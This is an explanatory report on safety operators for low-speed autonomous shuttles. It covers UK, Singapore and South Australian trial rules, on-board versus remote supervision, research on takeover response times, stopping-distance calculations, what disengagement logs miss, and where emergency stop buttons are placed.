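# Human safety operators for low-speed autonomous vehicles: emergency duties, and on-board versus remote supervision

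## Who supervises a low-speed autonomous vehicle, and what the rules ask of them

A low-speed autonomous vehicle is a shuttle, small bus, pod or delivery robot that drives itself on limited routes, usually at 10 to 40 km/h. Its automated driving system, the hardware and software that steer, accelerate and brake, normally does the driving. Many of these vehicles also have a safety operator, a trained person who watches the vehicle continuously and can intervene when it goes wrong. The operator might be a former taxi driver in a driving seat, an attendant standing next to a stop button, or someone at a desk several kilometres away. What operators can do in an emergency and what regulators expect of them depend on which of these roles they have.

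### A typical shuttle service

One fairly typical service runs in Punggol, a residential district of Singapore. *New Autonomous Shuttle Services to be Progressively Deployed in Punggol* (2025), from the Land Transport Authority, the city's transport regulator, describes a plan for three fixed routes of 10 to 12 km, with four to seven stops each, and vehicles with five to eight seats. A full run takes 35 to 55 minutes, an average of 13 to 18 km/h including stops.

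Before any passenger boards, each shuttle has to pass a test on a closed circuit. It then drives the route without passengers. During these runs, the operating company maps the road in detail, calibrates the sensors and checks the software, while the safety operators learn the local traffic. Each shuttle has sensors and cameras that cover 360 degrees, but Singapore's senior minister of state for transport promised residents, in *Speech by Ms Sun Xueling*, that a safety operator would be aboard on these runs too.

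The authority's plan keeps the operator aboard afterwards, through the free trial rides and into the paid service. The authority set 1 April 2026 as the first day of public rides (Land Transport Authority, *Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol Open for Public Rides*, 2026). The local news site Mothership (2026) reported that fully remote operation would come only after the vehicles had proved safe and reliable on the routes.

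*Inside Punggol's Autonomous Shuttle Trial*, a first-hand account from LKYCIC, an urban research centre at a Singapore university, describes the work of Sarah, a safety operator who used to drive private hire cars. She sat in the driver's seat without steering, watching the road and ready to take over. Near a shopping plaza, another autonomous shuttle tried to enter a narrow path just as hers was leaving it, and a safety operator had to clear the bottleneck. This was only an inconvenience, but taking control and giving it back carries its own risk. After an incident during the rollout, the acting transport minister, Jeffrey Siow, told parliament in *Managing Teething Issues of Autonomous Vehicle Shuttle Implementation in Punggol* that the regulator and one of the operating companies had reviewed their procedures for switching between autonomous and manual driving.

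Sarah's shuttle has a driver's seat. Many purpose-built shuttles have none, and no steering wheel or pedals either, so the person on board stands or sits among the passengers. Hence a distinction that matters for everything that follows. A safety driver is a safety operator who can control both speed and steering. Somebody whose only control is an emergency stop, which brings the vehicle to a halt at once and does nothing to steer it, is a safety operator but not a safety driver. (Regulators are looser with the two terms. Singapore calls Sarah a safety operator, and she is both.)

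### On board, in sight or remote

A safety operator on board feels the braking, hears the passengers and sees the road through the windows. An operator outside the vehicle walks or drives along with it, keeping it in sight, and usually carries a handheld control. Singapore required both in 2014, when it allowed a small shuttle called the Navia onto the road by special order. According to the legal publisher Legal Wires, the order required a qualified person with a driving licence on board and a second person, on foot or in another vehicle, who could control the shuttle by wireless remote.

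The third place for a supervisor is out of sight of the vehicle, where a remote operator monitors, advises or drives it over a network. The operator sees only what the vehicle's cameras and sensors send. Cameras, the network and computers delay both what the operator sees and any commands they send, and this delay is called latency.

The term "remote operator" covers three different jobs. In remote monitoring, a person follows the vehicle's position, camera images and fault messages. In remote assistance, a person answers the vehicle's questions or approves a manoeuvre while the automated driving system keeps driving. For example, if a delivery van blocks the lane and the shuttle stops behind it, a remote assistant looks at the images and approves a path across the centre line, but the shuttle still steers itself and must brake for an oncoming cyclist. In remote driving, a person steers,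 accelerates and brakes over the network in real time.

A monitor who continuously watches one vehicle and can stop it is a safety operator, but an assistant who waits for calls from a dozen vehicles is not, because nobody is watching when a vehicle makes a mistake without calling. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) makes a similar distinction for British services that run without a safety driver, limiting remote assistance to advice.

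### Who catches the vehicle's errors

Engineers sort automated vehicles into levels, most often on a scale from 0 to 5 that the engineering society SAE International maintains. The most important boundary for the safety operator's job is between vehicles that rely on a human to catch their errors and vehicles that must handle errors without human help.

The November 2023 version of the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice*, the UK government's guide to trials in public places, defines several levels of automation. A conditionally automated vehicle (roughly SAE level 3) needs a safety driver as its fallback, who must respond to a takeover request, the vehicle's signal for the human to take control. A highly automated vehicle (level 4) needs no human fallback in the situations it can handle, which might be motorways or low-speed areas. A fully automated vehicle (level 5) could complete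 any journey that a competent human driver could. Driver-assistance features such as cruise control rank below these levels and only support a human driver.

A vehicle with no human to take over needs a minimal risk condition, the safest stable state it can reach by itself after a failure, often a stop. The British examples are slowing down, stopping completely or moving to a safe harbour, and ideally the vehicle ends up where it endangers no other road user. The South Australian government's *Automated Vehicle Trials Safety Assurance Framework* (2019) is stricter, requiring a vehicle whose minimal risk condition involves stopping to stop in a legal parking or stopping area. A shuttle that halts in the middle of a junction would not comply.

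A vehicle should enter a minimal risk condition when it leaves its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its automated driving system is designed. The definition can be as simple as a list of streets, or "not in snow", to take an example from the UK government's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). In South Australia, an organisation that wants to run a trial must specify at least the road types, the area, the speed range, complex junctions and merges, regional quirks of road design, any interface with railways or traffic lights, and the weather and time of day. It must then show that the system drives safely inside those limits, cannot operate outside them, and can reach a minimal risk condition if it leaves them.

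A vehicle's automation level describes what it can do once the technology is finished, so a shuttle on trial may be level 4 by design and still depend on a human for its safety at all times. The British code therefore called for the safety driver to monitor both the traffic and the vehicle's systems, and to be ready to resume control "even if the system does not issue a takeover demand".

That last condition is central to the job, because a vehicle can request help or bring itself to a safe stop only when it has detected that something is wrong. If its sensors miss a pedestrian, the software treats the road as clear. This is an unannounced failure, a driving error that the vehicle does not report and the human must notice unaided. The vehicle issues no takeover request and does not enter a minimal risk condition, so whoever is watching is the only safeguard left.

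British law draws the same line. The Department for Transport's pilot scheme excludes any vehicle that needs a safety driver while the automated driving system is engaged, even if that person only monitors "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". Such a vehicle is considered to be on trial, not "driving itself" in the legal sense. The UK government has told local authorities that its driver or operator keeps the same responsibility as anyone else driving a vehicle. An attendant who rarely intervenes is therefore still legally much like a driver.

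### The UK code: a human who can take over, or at least stop the vehicle

The UK's trialling code is a useful example because its requirements varied with place and speed. The Department for Transport published the first version in 2015 and put a revision out for comment in 2019. *An updated driverless testing code for the UK recognises remote operators* (2021), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, highlighted the change in that revision named in its title. The wording below is from the version of 30 November 2023, which the department has since revised.

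Britain's rules let an organisation trial any level of automation on any road without a permit or a surety bond. It needed a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a driver or operator, in or out of the vehicle, who was "ready, able, and willing to resume control".

To be able to resume control, the supervisor needed a full view of the road ahead. On a public road, they also needed a driving licence for the right category of vehicle, even if the vehicle drove itself the whole way, and the department strongly recommended several years' experience. They had to know what the system could and could not do, and exactly how control passed between human and vehicle. The code had rules on conduct and hours to keep them alert and ready. The department also suggested that organisers consider a second safety driver or operator.

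The safety driver could be "in or out of the vehicle", but the department expected them to be inside in most cases. An organisation that wanted its operator elsewhere had to explain credibly, in its safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that the trial is safe to run), how that person would comply with traffic law written for people in driving seats. One such law forbids anyone to leave a motor vehicle unattended with its engine running. The matching technical standard, BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), applies only where the safety driver or operator is in the vehicle.

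The requirements were lower away from public roads, such as in a car park. There, a vehicle with a maximum speed of 15 mph (24 km/h) needed only a person who could apply an emergency stop. That person did not have to be able to steer, and a driving licence was strongly recommended but not legally required.

The department gave no reason for the difference, but speed and traffic probably explain it. A vehicle at 15 mph has a quarter of the kinetic energy it would have at 30 mph, and where there is no through traffic, a shuttle that stops suddenly is unlikely to have a lorry behind it. On a public road, stopping to avoid one danger may expose the vehicle to another, and somebody must then be able to drive it away.

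The 2023 code was unclear about shuttles with no steering wheel, many of which run on public roads. It stated that safety drivers and operators, at every level of automation, must be able to take control at all times. But it also defined the safety operator, with these shuttles in mind, as a person who need not be in a driving seat and who can "override the automated operation" at any time. Pressing a stop button counts as overriding in ordinary English, but it is much more doubtful that it counts as taking control. The difference matters because a vehicle would need different equipment to meet each description.

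The department may have meant to tidy this up when it revised the code on 24 June 2026. The update history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019) says the revision was meant to simplify and clarify the safety driver requirements, make the terminology more consistent and update contact details. The basic duty to have a driver probably remains, since it rests on road traffic law, which the code explains but does not create. The government had also restated that duty in the old words as recently as March 2026. The 15 mph minimum has a weaker basis because it was an expectation in the code itself, so anyone planning a trial now should use the June 2026 text rather than the 2023 wording.

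### Singapore and South Australia

In Singapore, by contrast, the regulator decides in each case who must supervise an autonomous vehicle trial. Running a trial on the roads without authorisation carries a fine of up to S$2,000 for a first offence and S$5,000 for a repeat. Under the Singapore Ministry of Transport's *Road Traffic (Autonomous Motor Vehicles) Rules 2017* (2017), the regulator can require a qualified safety driver who sits in the vehicle, monitors it and takes over if necessary. Alternatively, it can require a qualified safety operator who has the same two tasks, but the rules do not specify where the operator must be. The general rules therefore do not require a human on board, but the regulator can do so for individual services, as it did for every phase in Punggol. For trials on public paths, the Land Transport Authority also expects the safety operator to watch the vehicle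 and its surroundings whenever the vehicle moves.

The Singapore rules also require a data recorder that logs every operator override and whether the vehicle was in manual, autonomous or teleoperation (remote driving) mode. After an accident, investigators can use this record to establish who or what was driving. The British code included a similar expectation.

South Australia allows supervision on board or remotely, but the state's transport minister has the final say on every trial. An organisation that uses a remote safety driver must declare where that person will sit, what they will monitor, when they will drive in place of the automated system, and how it will keep the link and the control room secure. Both on-board and remote operators need an ordinary car licence and a check that clears them to work with children. Presumably officials require the check because the operator might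 be the only adult in charge of a shuttle with a child on it.

### What a human may have to do in an emergency

Those child checks are a reminder that an emergency can ask for more than braking. A human may have to do any of six things, and rarely all of them at once:

1. Notice the danger. British trial vehicles were meant to sound an audible warning when the technology failed, but an unannounced failure comes with no warning at all.
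2. Stop the vehicle, with a brake pedal, an emergency stop or a command over the network.
3. Warn others. This might mean sounding the horn, waving back a driver who is about to pull out, or telling standing passengers to hold on.
4. Move the vehicle, if it has stopped somewhere dangerous. A person who has only a stop button cannot do this.
5. Help passengers. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that its members had heard no convincing proposals for protecting passengers from assault or coercion, or for helping them in a medical emergency, in vehicles with no driver. Older and disabled passengers may also need a hand getting in and out.
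6. Call for help, and deal with what comes after. In Britain a driver in a collision that causes injury or damage must stop, give their details and report it to the police within 24 hours. Fire and ambulance crews may need somebody who can explain an unfamiliar vehicle to them, and the Department for Transport advised organisers to arrange that before the trial began.

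## How fast people respond, and how far the vehicle travels meanwhile

Noticing the danger and stopping the vehicle are the two duties on that list that must be done within seconds. Suppose a shuttle is approaching a parked van, a pedestrian steps out from behind it, and the sensors miss her. The safety operator has to see her, judge that the shuttle will not avoid her on its own, decide what to do, and get a hand or foot to the control. The brakes then take a moment to engage, and the shuttle travels further before it stops. Response time runs from the first visible sign of danger, here the pedestrian's first step into view, to the operator's action on the control.

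It is hard for an operator to judge whether the shuttle will cope with a hazard, because a shuttle that is about to brake for a pedestrian behaves, for a while, exactly like one that has not detected her. Waiting to find out delays the operator's response, but never waiting leads to many needless stops. Most experiments on car drivers remove this judgement, because a takeover request tells the drivers when to act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), for example, divides a takeover into perceiving a signal, processing it, choosing a response, moving the hands and feet into position, and steering or braking.

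### Stopping distance and impact speed

The distance a vehicle needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where d is the stopping distance in metres, v is the speed in metres per second, t is the time in seconds from the first visible sign of danger until the brakes act, and a is the deceleration in metres per second squared. The vehicle covers v·t metres at full speed before anything happens, and v²/(2a) metres while braking. Strictly speaking, t is the response time plus the brakes' own delay. The examples below leave that delay out, which flatters the results a little. (For a remote operator, t also includes the latency of the network.)

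Now put an obstacle D metres ahead at the moment it becomes visible. By the time the brakes act, D − v·t metres remain. Steady braking over a distance s reduces the square of the speed by 2as, so the vehicle reaches the obstacle at a speed of

√(v² − 2a(D − v·t)).

If the quantity under the root is zero or negative, the vehicle stops in time. If v·t is larger than D, the formula no longer applies, because the vehicle hits at full speed before anyone has braked.

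If a shuttle is travelling at 20 km/h (5.6 m/s) and its operator takes 1.2 s to respond to an obstacle 10 m ahead, the shuttle covers 6.7 m before it starts to slow down. Braking at 3 m/s², it needs another 5.1 m to stop but has only 3.3 m, so it hits the obstacle at √(30.9 − 20.0) = 3.3 m/s (about 12 km/h), with about a third of its original kinetic energy.

The same calculation for other speeds and response times, again with braking at 3 m/s² and an obstacle 10 m ahead, gives these stopping distances and outcomes:

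| Speed | Response in 0.5 s | Response in 1.2 s | Response in 2.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 2.7 m, stops in time | 4.6 m, stops in time | 6.8 m, stops in time |
| 15 km/h | 5.0 m, stops in time | 7.9 m, stops in time | 11.2 m, hits at 10 km/h |
| 20 km/h | 7.9 m, stops in time | 11.8 m, hits at 12 km/h | 16.3 m, hits at 20 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 15.7 m, hits at 21 km/h | 21.6 m, hits at 30 km/h | 28.2 m, hits at 30 km/h |

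Almost any operator response is fast enough at 10 km/h, but even a very quick one is too slow at 30 km/h. At speeds in between, the outcome depends on fractions of a second. At 20 km/h, for example, an operator who responds in 0.87 s avoids the collision altogether, while one who takes 1.8 s is too late to help.

At these speeds, response time usually matters more than braking. The distance covered during the response grows in proportion to speed, while the braking distance grows with its square, so the braking distance is larger only at higher speeds. The two distances are equal when v = 2at, where a is the deceleration and t is the response time. For a response time of 1.2 s and braking at 3 m/s², that speed is 26 km/h. At 10 km/h, the response accounts for nearly three-quarters of the stopping distance.

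Better brakes could also save the pedestrian in the worked example, but they would have to slow the shuttle at 4.6 m/s², 50% harder than in the example, which could throw standing passengers to the floor. Responding a third of a second sooner would save the pedestrian without the harder braking.

### Responses to a takeover request

Most research on response times concerns car drivers who have handed over the driving, often to do something else, and then get a takeover request. In 2017, Eriksson and Stanton found that non-emergency takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 s, with a long tail of slow responses (recounted in Wang and Zhou, 2026, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*). That range became a standard warning against relying on averages.

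The upper end of the range doesn't show how fast people can respond in a hurry, though, because drivers take longer when they have more time. Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier studies and compared the time drivers had available with the time they took. According to Zhang and colleagues, drivers with 3 s available took 1.1 s on average, those with 4 s took 2.1 s, and those with 7 s took 3.0 s.

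Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis covered 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies. Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, and the drivers had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. Average times ranged from under a second, when drivers had to brake for a bright red stop sign, to almost 20 s after a request with a 60-second countdown. Drivers were quicker when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a phone or other device, or when a task took their eyes off the road, while age made no consistent difference.

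The average across those 520 figures is 2.72 s, and people still quote it widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles from 2010 to 2025, contrasts it with an average of 1.14 s across 1,143 takeovers in real cars, which Favarò and colleagues had collected in 2019. The cars came from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 s.

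Liang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that simulators and real cars can give quite different results. What the drivers were doing may explain just as much of the gap. Those in the real cars were most likely test drivers watching for trouble, whereas many of those in the simulators were reading, watching videos or talking on the phone. If so, the lower figure is the better guide to how fast an attentive safety operator responds, though it probably describes people in a driving seat with a pedal under one foot.

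The review found no single takeover time that suits every situation. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 s in light traffic and 3.5 s in heavy traffic. A minority of drivers take far longer than average, so a system designed around the average gives them too little time. Liang and colleagues prefer that the vehicle predict how long the particular driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. The buffer should not be too long, because takeovers get worse again when the warning comes earlier than needed.

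A quick takeover is not always a good one, either. In a meta-analysis of 51 studies, Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and sharper steering, according to a summary by NRSO, a Greek road safety observatory. In a shuttle, such manoeuvres could injure standing passengers even without a collision.

In the largest recent study, Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using driver assistance in ordinary driving on real roads. These drivers were supposed to be supervising, and they often stepped in without any request. That makes the data closer to a safety operator's work than most simulator studies, but it also leaves the start of each response unknown. Wang and Zhou therefore timed events from the moment the assistance switched off. In 65.6% of the takeovers where drivers braked or steered, they started before that moment,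 typically by less than a tenth of a second.

In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those, the time to collision at the current closing speed fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 s after the assistance switched off. Taking control does not end the danger at once, and an experiment that measures only the time until the driver first touches a pedal does not capture the danger that remains.

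A takeover request can come too late to help. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* reports tests of two real cars that drifted out of their lane when their systems reached their limits. The requests came on average 0.56 s and 0.47 s before the car left the lane. Hardly anyone responds that fast, so the warning would not have helped a driver who relied on it.

### When the vehicle gives no warning

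Most of these experiments start timing at a signal, but an unannounced failure, which researchers also call a "silent failure", comes without one. A handful of simulator studies have timed how people respond to such failures.

The most detailed study is *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020). Twenty staff and students of the University of Leeds sat in a simulator that drove itself round a bend at 8 m/s (29 km/h), a speed that suits shuttles. During each 15-second trial, the steering developed an error, which could be trivial or severe, and no alarm sounded. The participants kept their hands loosely on the wheel and took over by pulling a paddle behind it.

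Mole and colleagues described each failure by F, the time the car would take to leave the road if nobody did anything. When drivers took over, they had on average about 0.33 + 0.36F seconds left. Their response time was the rest of F, or roughly 0.64F − 0.33 seconds. That gives 1.1 s for the most abrupt failure that they repeated (F = 2.2 s) and 2.7 s for a gentler one (F = 4.7 s). Drivers responded more slowly to the gentler failure but still had more time to spare.

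The drivers almost always kept the car on the road, leaving it only nine times in the experiment. But they knew failures were coming, each driver saw dozens, and the simulated road had no traffic. Mole and colleagues called their predictions a best case. For a failure with F = 2 s, they expected an attentive driver to run off the road 1.3% of the time, and 4.4% of the time if the driver was also listening for certain letters in a stream of speech. They then added another second of delay, roughly what surprise adds to a driver's response, and applied the model to bends on a rural road and a motorway. In more than three-quarters of these failures, the car ended up outside the lane.

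About 61% of the variation in the drivers' safety margins came from differences between trials by the same person, and only 35% from differences between people. An operator who is fast on average will therefore still be slow some of the time, and recruiters cannot use a reaction test to predict when.

Other experiments had much worse outcomes. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes one in which 32 drivers in a simulator met the limits of an assistance system on a bend. They took between 1.18 and 1.74 s to steer, partly because they first had to get their hands back on the wheel, and none stayed in the lane. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a literature review, cites another in which 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning.

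The response times in the 32-driver experiment are not much longer than those for Mole and colleagues' most abrupt failures. The outcomes probably differed because of how sharp each failure was, where the drivers' hands were and how much they expected trouble. Whether a response is fast enough depends on the time available.

Besides making steering errors, a shuttle may fail to detect a person while following its lane perfectly. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that case. Its 48 drivers sat in a moving simulator that drove itself through a town and six times failed to react to a hazard, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light or a parked car pulling out. Each hazard, or some clue to it, was in view for around 10 s. The drivers had practised one such failure beforehand, and three-quarters of them had a windscreen display intended to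 help.

Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed, about one in seven. The average takeover came about 1.1 s before the collision. This margin was 0.6 s shorter at night, and about 1.1 s shorter when the hazard was hidden at first than when it was in plain view.

Wang, He and colleagues counted any clear movement of the brake or steering wheel as a success, so we cannot tell from their figures who would have stopped in time. We can estimate this with the formulas above. With 1.1 s left and braking at 3 m/s², a vehicle at 20 km/h has 6.1 m available and needs 5.1 m, so it stops in time. At 30 km/h it has 9.2 m and needs 11.6 m, so it collides at about 14 km/h. The highest speed at which it can stop in time is about 24 km/h. A low enough speed can therefore prevent a collision when the operator responds late, but it does not help when the operator never acts, as happened with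 one in seven.

### Why people wait

Attentive people seem to respond so late largely because the eye responds to how fast things appear to grow. As a vehicle approaches an obstacle, the obstacle fills a growing angle θ of the field of view, an effect known as looming. Dividing θ by its rate of growth gives τ, an estimate of the time left before contact. Safe-D (2021), a US road safety research programme, fitted several models to drivers' responses in crashes, near-crashes and a simulator experiment on silent failures. Models based on looming did better than those that assumed a fixed reaction time.

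Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, built on the same idea. In their model, a driver gathers visual evidence that something is wrong and brakes when the total passes a threshold, so stronger evidence leads to a faster response. They set up the model using five simulator studies in which the vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly. The average time between that vehicle starting to brake and the driver braking ranged from 1.04 to 3.32 s, in groups of 8 to 48 people. The group that responded fastest was following 1.3 s behind the vehicle ahead, and the slowest group was following 5 s behind.

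Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues then ran their own experiment at motorway speed. Some drivers had ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed regardless of traffic. Others had adaptive cruise control, which normally brakes for the vehicle ahead but in this experiment failed to, without warning the driver. The drivers with adaptive cruise control braked later. The researchers suggested two explanations. Supervising the system may make drivers less alert, so they take longer to build up evidence that they need to brake. Or drivers may expect the car to brake, and so discount the looming of the vehicle ahead, which they would see even if the system were working.

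The second explanation is more troubling for shuttles, because it would apply even to an alert operator who knows the vehicle well. Suppose a shuttle travelling at 20 km/h normally brakes gently, at 1.5 m/s², and stops 2 m short of an obstacle. It would start to brake 12.3 m away. An operator who notices at that point that it has not braked has 1.3 s to act before even braking at 3 m/s² would be too late to avoid a collision, which is just about feasible. If the shuttle normally brakes late, at 3 m/s², it starts only 7.1 m away, and the operator has less than 0.4 s. Braking early and gently therefore makes a shuttle much easier to supervise, as well as more comfortable, because the operator can notice a failure while there is still time to act.

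### From car drivers to shuttle operators

No published experiment appears to have timed how quickly safety operators of passenger shuttles respond to unannounced failures, although many services have depended on these operators. Any estimate therefore has to rely on figures for car drivers, and there are reasons to think shuttle operators could be either slower or faster.

Operators are at a disadvantage compared with the drivers in the experiments, nearly all of whom sat facing forward with a wheel in front of them and a pedal within reach. The shuttle involved in a minor collision in Las Vegas in 2017 had no steering wheel or brake pedal, according to METRO Magazine, a US trade magazine for public transport. An attendant standing in such a vehicle has to keep their balance and find a button or handheld controller, and how long that takes depends on where the control is. They may also be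 talking to a passenger. Failures are rarer in service than in any experiment, and attention declines over a long shift.

On the other hand, operators have training and a narrow task. They cover the same short route many times a day and get to know its blind corners, as well as the vehicle itself. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024) describes a trial in which operators recognised patterns in the shuttle's malfunctions and began to take over before anything went wrong. This only works for failures that recur, and a software update can presumably change the pattern suddenly.

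The required action is also often simpler, because pressing an emergency stop takes less thought than steering correctly on a bend. However, it still isn't easy to decide to stop a vehicle full of people because it might not brake by itself.

A response time of about 1 s seems realistic for an operator who is watching the right spot with a hand already on the control. For one who is not, 2 s or more is just as plausible, and some failures will go unnoticed. A single average is therefore a poor basis for approving a route. A planner could instead calculate the impact speed at each blind corner for responses of 1, 2 and 3 s, and for no response. If the impact speed with no response is unacceptable, the vehicle must go more slowly or be able to deal with the hazard without the operator.

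### What intervention logs leave out

Shuttle trials do produce plenty of data on how often operators took control. A switch from automated to manual driving is called a disengagement. One of the fuller accounts is the Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency's *The Loop Final Evaluation Report* (2024), on a free shuttle that ran for four months in 2023 in a San Francisco neighbourhood. The shuttles averaged 4 to 5 mph (7 to 8 km/h), and an attendant on board could drive them manually.

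The agency counted 358 disengagements in 3,015 miles (4,852 km) and 1,050 hours of service, or one every 13.6 km and about every three hours. In 57% of cases another vehicle was too close to the shuttle's path, and many of these vehicles were probably parked. In another 16% some other object was in the way. Lost signals and fault codes caused most of the rest. The attendant typically drove round the obstacle and switched the automation back on.

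Very little of this was emergency work. The agency defined a disengagement as the vehicle leaving autonomous mode and requesting manual operation, so almost by definition the vehicle alerted the operator to these failures. The log contains no response times, but they would not be very informative because the shuttle was usually unable to proceed and waiting for help.

For *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) drove a converted Volkswagen van for 236 km on city streets, rural roads and a stretch of highway, with a safety driver at the wheel and a remote operator on call. A human initiated all 30 disengagements because the system could not detect when it was beyond its limits. The team then reviewed the recordings to establish what had happened each time.

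Perception errors caused 12 of the 30 interventions. In eight of these, the software lost track of an object that was still there. Once it lost track of a bus directly ahead, and the van began to accelerate into it. Planning errors caused another eight interventions, mostly because the van got stuck behind parked vehicles, and the remote operator resolved five of these deadlocks. Hardware faults caused three, and in two of those the van lost control in the middle of a turn and nearly hit the edge of the road. Another intervention came from an error of about 2 m in the van's estimate of its own position. In the remaining six, nothing was wrong and the van would have managed by itself.

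The van needed a human every 7.9 km and the Treasure Island shuttle every 13.6 km, but these figures don't show which vehicle is safer. The van drove at up to about 100 km/h in mixed traffic while the shuttle moved at a jogging pace, and one count consists mainly of requests by the vehicle while the other consists of decisions by people. Raw counts can mislead even within a single service. On Treasure Island, disengagements rose from 36 in the first month to 101 in the second, but the shuttles also covered far more distance, so the rate barely changed, from one every 9.9 miles to one every 9.2.

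Many logs also lack the detail needed to sort the cases. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) examined the disengagement reports that companies had filed for 2022 and 2023. Human drivers had initiated 86% of the disengagements on average, in some cases purely out of caution, but only 4% of the reports had a distinct description of what happened. In the trial where operators learned to anticipate malfunctions, the manufacturer refused to release its operating data. Logs can support more modest claims about a vehicle. *Evaluation Tools for Low-Speed Automated Vehicle (LSAV) Transit Readiness of the Area*, which covers a trial of an EasyMile EZ10 shuttle, concludes from frequent disengagements that the vehicle was not yet working at level 4 on moderately complex routes.

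Intervention logs cannot show how reliable the operator is. That would require the share of dangerous failures that the operator caught, but the logs count caught failures together with needless stops and do not record missed ones.

Suppose two shuttles each make ten dangerous errors in a month. One operator catches all ten but also stops 20 times unnecessarily. The other catches six and makes no unnecessary stops. The logs show 30 interventions for the first shuttle and six for the second, so the second service looks better even though its operator missed four errors. Those four errors may go unrecorded if nobody was in the way.

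Reviewing the recordings, as Seegert and colleagues did, can separate needless stops from necessary ones. But they reviewed only moments when somebody had intervened, so their method would not find interventions that operators missed. To detect those, a trial would have to search all its recordings for errors, or stage failures on a closed course and count how many the operators catch.

Missed interventions tend to be discovered only after a collision. In the first weeks of the Treasure Island shuttle service, a driver rolled through a stop sign and turned left across the path of a shuttle that had right of way. The shuttle detected the car and braked hard, but the attendant did not press the emergency stop, and the two vehicles collided at low speed. Nobody was hurt. The Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency wrote that pressing the button might have stopped the shuttle sooner and possibly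 prevented the collision. The attendant may well have felt the hard braking and concluded that there was no need to intervene.

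## The emergency stop: where it must be, and what it can and cannot do

An emergency stop, like the one the Treasure Island attendant did not press, is most useful when a shuttle is heading for something and has not begun to brake. In several of the best-documented accidents, though, the shuttle had already braked by itself, and the people on board instead needed a horn, a way to move the shuttle, or a gentler stop.

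### What happens when someone presses it

The fullest public description of a shuttle's stop button comes from NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The shuttle was a Navya Arma, a French vehicle for 15 passengers with no steering wheel or pedals. Pressing either of its two emergency stop buttons does three things:

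1. It turns off the motor, so the shuttle has no drive even if a software fault is still commanding it forward.
2. It applies three types of brakes. If one type fails, the other two still slow the shuttle.
3. It turns on flashing hazard lights, which warn other drivers.

The emergency stop does not steer the shuttle, sound its horn or open its doors. The shuttle stops on the path it was following, even if that leaves it in a junction. Passengers who need to get out quickly can use emergency release handles on the doors or, if the doors are blocked, break the central window with a hammer.

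When a vehicle is already braking, pressing the emergency stop helps less the more the vehicle has slowed. Suppose a shuttle is braking gently at 1.5 m/s² and the button doubles this to 3 m/s². Pressing it at 20 km/h shortens the remaining stopping distance from 10.3 m to 5.1 m, but pressing it at 5 km/h saves only about 30 cm. An operator who waits to see whether the shuttle will stop therefore loses most of the button's benefit.

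Manufacturers and journalists also use "emergency stop" for hard braking that the vehicle starts by itself, which causes confusion after accidents. An operator who is about to press a button can glance behind for traffic or shout to passengers to hold on, but when the vehicle brakes automatically, the operator finds out at the same moment as everyone else. Below, "emergency stop" means only the control that a person presses, and "automatic braking" means braking that the vehicle starts by itself.

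### Where the button should be

On the Navya, the two buttons are on the wall opposite the doors, one on each side of the central window. An attendant who stands at the doors to welcome passengers is therefore across the cabin from them. A step towards the wall might take half a second, during which a shuttle at 20 km/h travels 2.8 m. In the earlier example of an obstacle 10 m ahead, the operator had only 0.87 s to avoid a collision, so that step would take up more than half of the available time.

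Designers can borrow from the rules for factory machinery. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2020), the international standard ISO 3691-4, covers driverless industrial trucks, such as the automated carriers that move pallets around warehouses. It places the emergency stop among "protective devices and complementary measures", next to the detection of people in the truck's path. Its introduction also ranks the ways of reducing risk. Manufacturers should first remove hazards through design, then protect people from the hazards that remain, and then inform users and specify any training. Applied to a shuttle, this ranking favours lower speeds and better detection over an attendant with a button. (ISO 13850 covers emergency stops on machinery in general, and ISO 22737 covers low-speed automated driving systems.)

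Permits tend to specify what the operator must be able to do, but not how close the operator must be to the control. Before the Las Vegas service began, its operating company, Keolis, told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that trained attendants would be on board and positioned to take control if needed. In its application form, Nevada asked Keolis to affirm that the shuttle could alert its operator to take control if the technology failed. As NTSB summarises them, neither commitment set a maximum distance between the attendant and a control. Similarly, for places like car parks, the 2023 British code called for a person who could apply an emergency stop.

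A regulator could make such a requirement much firmer without prescribing a distance by having the operating company measure how long its operators take to press the button after a signal. The company would time them from every place where they stand or sit during a shift, including the doorway and the wheelchair space. The slowest time, plus an allowance for noticing the danger, would help set the speed limit for the route. These tests would also reveal obstructions that a distance rule might miss, such as a pushchair parked below the button.

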